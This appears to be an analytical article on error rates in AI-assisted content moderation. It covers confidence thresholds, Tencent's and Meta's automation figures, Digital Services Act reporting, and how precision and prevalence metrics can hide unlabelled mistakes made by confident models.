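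Copying a verdict to other images increases the loss if the verdict is wrong. In the earlier example, a wrong removal costs 5 and a review costs 1. If a "yes" has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss for a single image is only 0.025, so a review isn't worthwhile. If the software copies the verdict to 200 images, the expected loss rises to 5, which justifies a review. A threshold for this kind of pipeline should therefore depend on the number of copies. The labelled images also help select candidates for the next round, so a wrong label can affect which ads the model examines later.

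*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system that relies on similarity and uses language models to improve accuracy on nuanced images. A similarity threshold shows how alike two items are, but without labelled examples it doesn't show how likely a verdict is to be right.

Tencent's system approves or blocks content without human review when a confidence score exceeds a preset threshold. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) evaluates a new training method for this system by the "stripping rate", or coverage, which is the share of items that skip review. This rate doesn't measure how many of the automated verdicts are wrong. A developer could raise it by making the model more confident, without changing any verdicts.

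In an offline test on a Tencent video platform, the new method raised the stripping rate, the share of items handled without human review, by 15.3%. The researchers say that this reduced the cost of human review by the same percentage. But a relative gain of 15.3% would cut the number of reviews by 15.3% only if the old system automated half of all items, in which case the share would rise to 57.7%. If it already automated 80%, the same gain would raise the share to 92.2% and cut reviews by 61%.

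### Replacing reviewers in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on AI. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said in a statement quoted by RTÉ that the systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

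Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises "AI-first enforcement" only where a model has consistently outperformed the existing system in tests. Every model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta doesn't disclose. People still make certain decisions, such as the final ruling when a user appeals the loss of an account. Reserving some types of decision for people resembles conditional delegation, and it protects users from a model's confident mistake only if their case is one of those types.

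Meta's announcement gives some results, but no error rate for confident verdicts. Meta says that one system found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. It also says that user reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%, which measures complaints rather than the accuracy of decisions.

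The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta in 2025, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same figures but no year for the first figure.

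If Meta routes these requests by confidence, going from 50% to 90% with the same model would require lowering the threshold and accepting less certain verdicts. In Hu's benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate was 4.4% on the most confident half of its verdicts and 7.3% on the most confident 80%. Meta could avoid such an increase by switching to a more accurate model. The Decoder reports that Meta has told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark for moderation, but no published figures compare the two models' error rates when each decides the same share of cases.

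Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It hasn't published the human error rate, so the models' error rate can't be calculated from this figure. The average also doesn't show which posts should go to people, because a model could make fewer mistakes overall and still do worse than reviewers on satire or in some languages. Dupré (2026), relaying reporting by the Guardian in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that employees have complained that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrong removals reversed. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. The employees' accounts indicate where errors may be concentrated, but not how common they are.

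### Error rates and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain how they use automation in moderation and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The Act doesn't require a breakdown by confidence, so a platform can comply without showing whether its most confident automated decisions are reliable.

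Platforms can also calculate an "error rate" in different ways. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 800 of them wrongly. If 100 of the wronged users appeal and the platform restores 80 posts, it could report that it reversed 0.8% of removals. If reviewers instead checked a random sample of all removals, they would find an error rate of about 8%.

Meta's own global figures show how much the definition matters.

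| Published | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10% to 20% may have been mistakes | Content removals in December 2024, excluding action against large spam attacks |
| March 2026 | Less than 0.1% removed wrongly | All content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter |
| H1 2026 report | Precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Content that Meta acted on for breaking its rules |

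The figure of less than 0.1% comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the precision figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A precision of 91% means about 9% of Meta's actions on Facebook were wrong. Both figures can be true. If people produced 100 billion posts and Meta removed 300 million, 9% of the removals would be 27 million posts, or 0.027% of everything produced. The precision figure is more useful for judging whether a removal was justified.

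Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates precision. People check a sample of the content Meta acted on, and in some cases two people judge each item and a third settles disagreements. The result covers decisions by both software and reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often the software alone is wrong. For example, if software made 60% of removals, precision would be 91% whether software were wrong on 5% of its removals and reviewers on 15% of theirs, or software on 12% and reviewers on 4.5%.

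Meta says that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the end of 2024 and March 2025. It also removed less content in many policy areas during that time, so the error rate may have fallen by less than half. For example, if 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes became 600 removals with 75 mistakes, the error rate would fall only from 15% to 12.5%. Meta credits higher confidence thresholds for part of the improvement, along with switching off faulty systems and adding review, but it doesn't report the effect of each.

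Meta changed its rules in January 2025, which makes comparisons over time harder. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the changes affected how the company assesses violations such as hate speech. If a platform permits a kind of post it used to ban, its models can record fewer misses without getting better at recognising that content.

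### Errors that never get a label

Human labels come mainly from the review queue, a problem that Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. As a result, a platform's data can look the same whether the automated verdicts are good or bad. In a hypothetical example, two language models each clear posts from the same queue of 10,000, of which 2,000 break the rules. Reviewers then judge the remaining posts without error.

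| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts cleared automatically | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations among the cleared posts | 250 | 600 |
| Posts left for reviewers | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Violations that reviewers find | 1,750 | 1,400 |
| Share of reviewed posts that are violations | 35% | 35% |

Both models raise the share of violations in the queue from 20% to 35%, and a manager might conclude from this that reviewers' time was being better used. Model B saves more work, but it is wrong on 10% of the posts it clears, twice Model A's rate. A manager who looked only at workload and the share of violations found would choose Model B.

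Appeals reveal some wrong removals, but only if users appeal and a reviewer agrees with them. They reveal much less about wrong approvals, because someone who posted a threat has no reason to report that the software left it up. Other users can report the threat, but if the software is confident again and clears their report without human review, the platform still has no human label for the post.

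Meta's prevalence measure, which is the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts, includes missed violations because it is based on samples that people label. However, it averages over all views. If the posts that language models clear from review queues got 0.1% of all views, and 5% of those views were of violations, these mistakes would add only 0.005 percentage points to prevalence. The increase might not be visible, because Meta usually publishes prevalence as a range about 0.01 percentage points wide, such as 0.07% to 0.08% for bullying on Facebook in early 2025.

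Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. On Instagram, the figure for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, not to more nudity. The company has also started using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the moderating model both classify an insult as a harmless phrase, the platform will leave the post up and then count it as non-violating. People would need to check some of the measuring model's confident labels to find such errors.

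A platform that already samples its decisions could measure how reliable its confidence scores are by recording the score for each sampled item. It could then report separate error rates for removals scored between 0.90 and 0.95 and those scored above 0.95. Approvals would need their own sample, with extra posts that a model had cleared from a review queue, because a random sample of all content would contain very few such posts.
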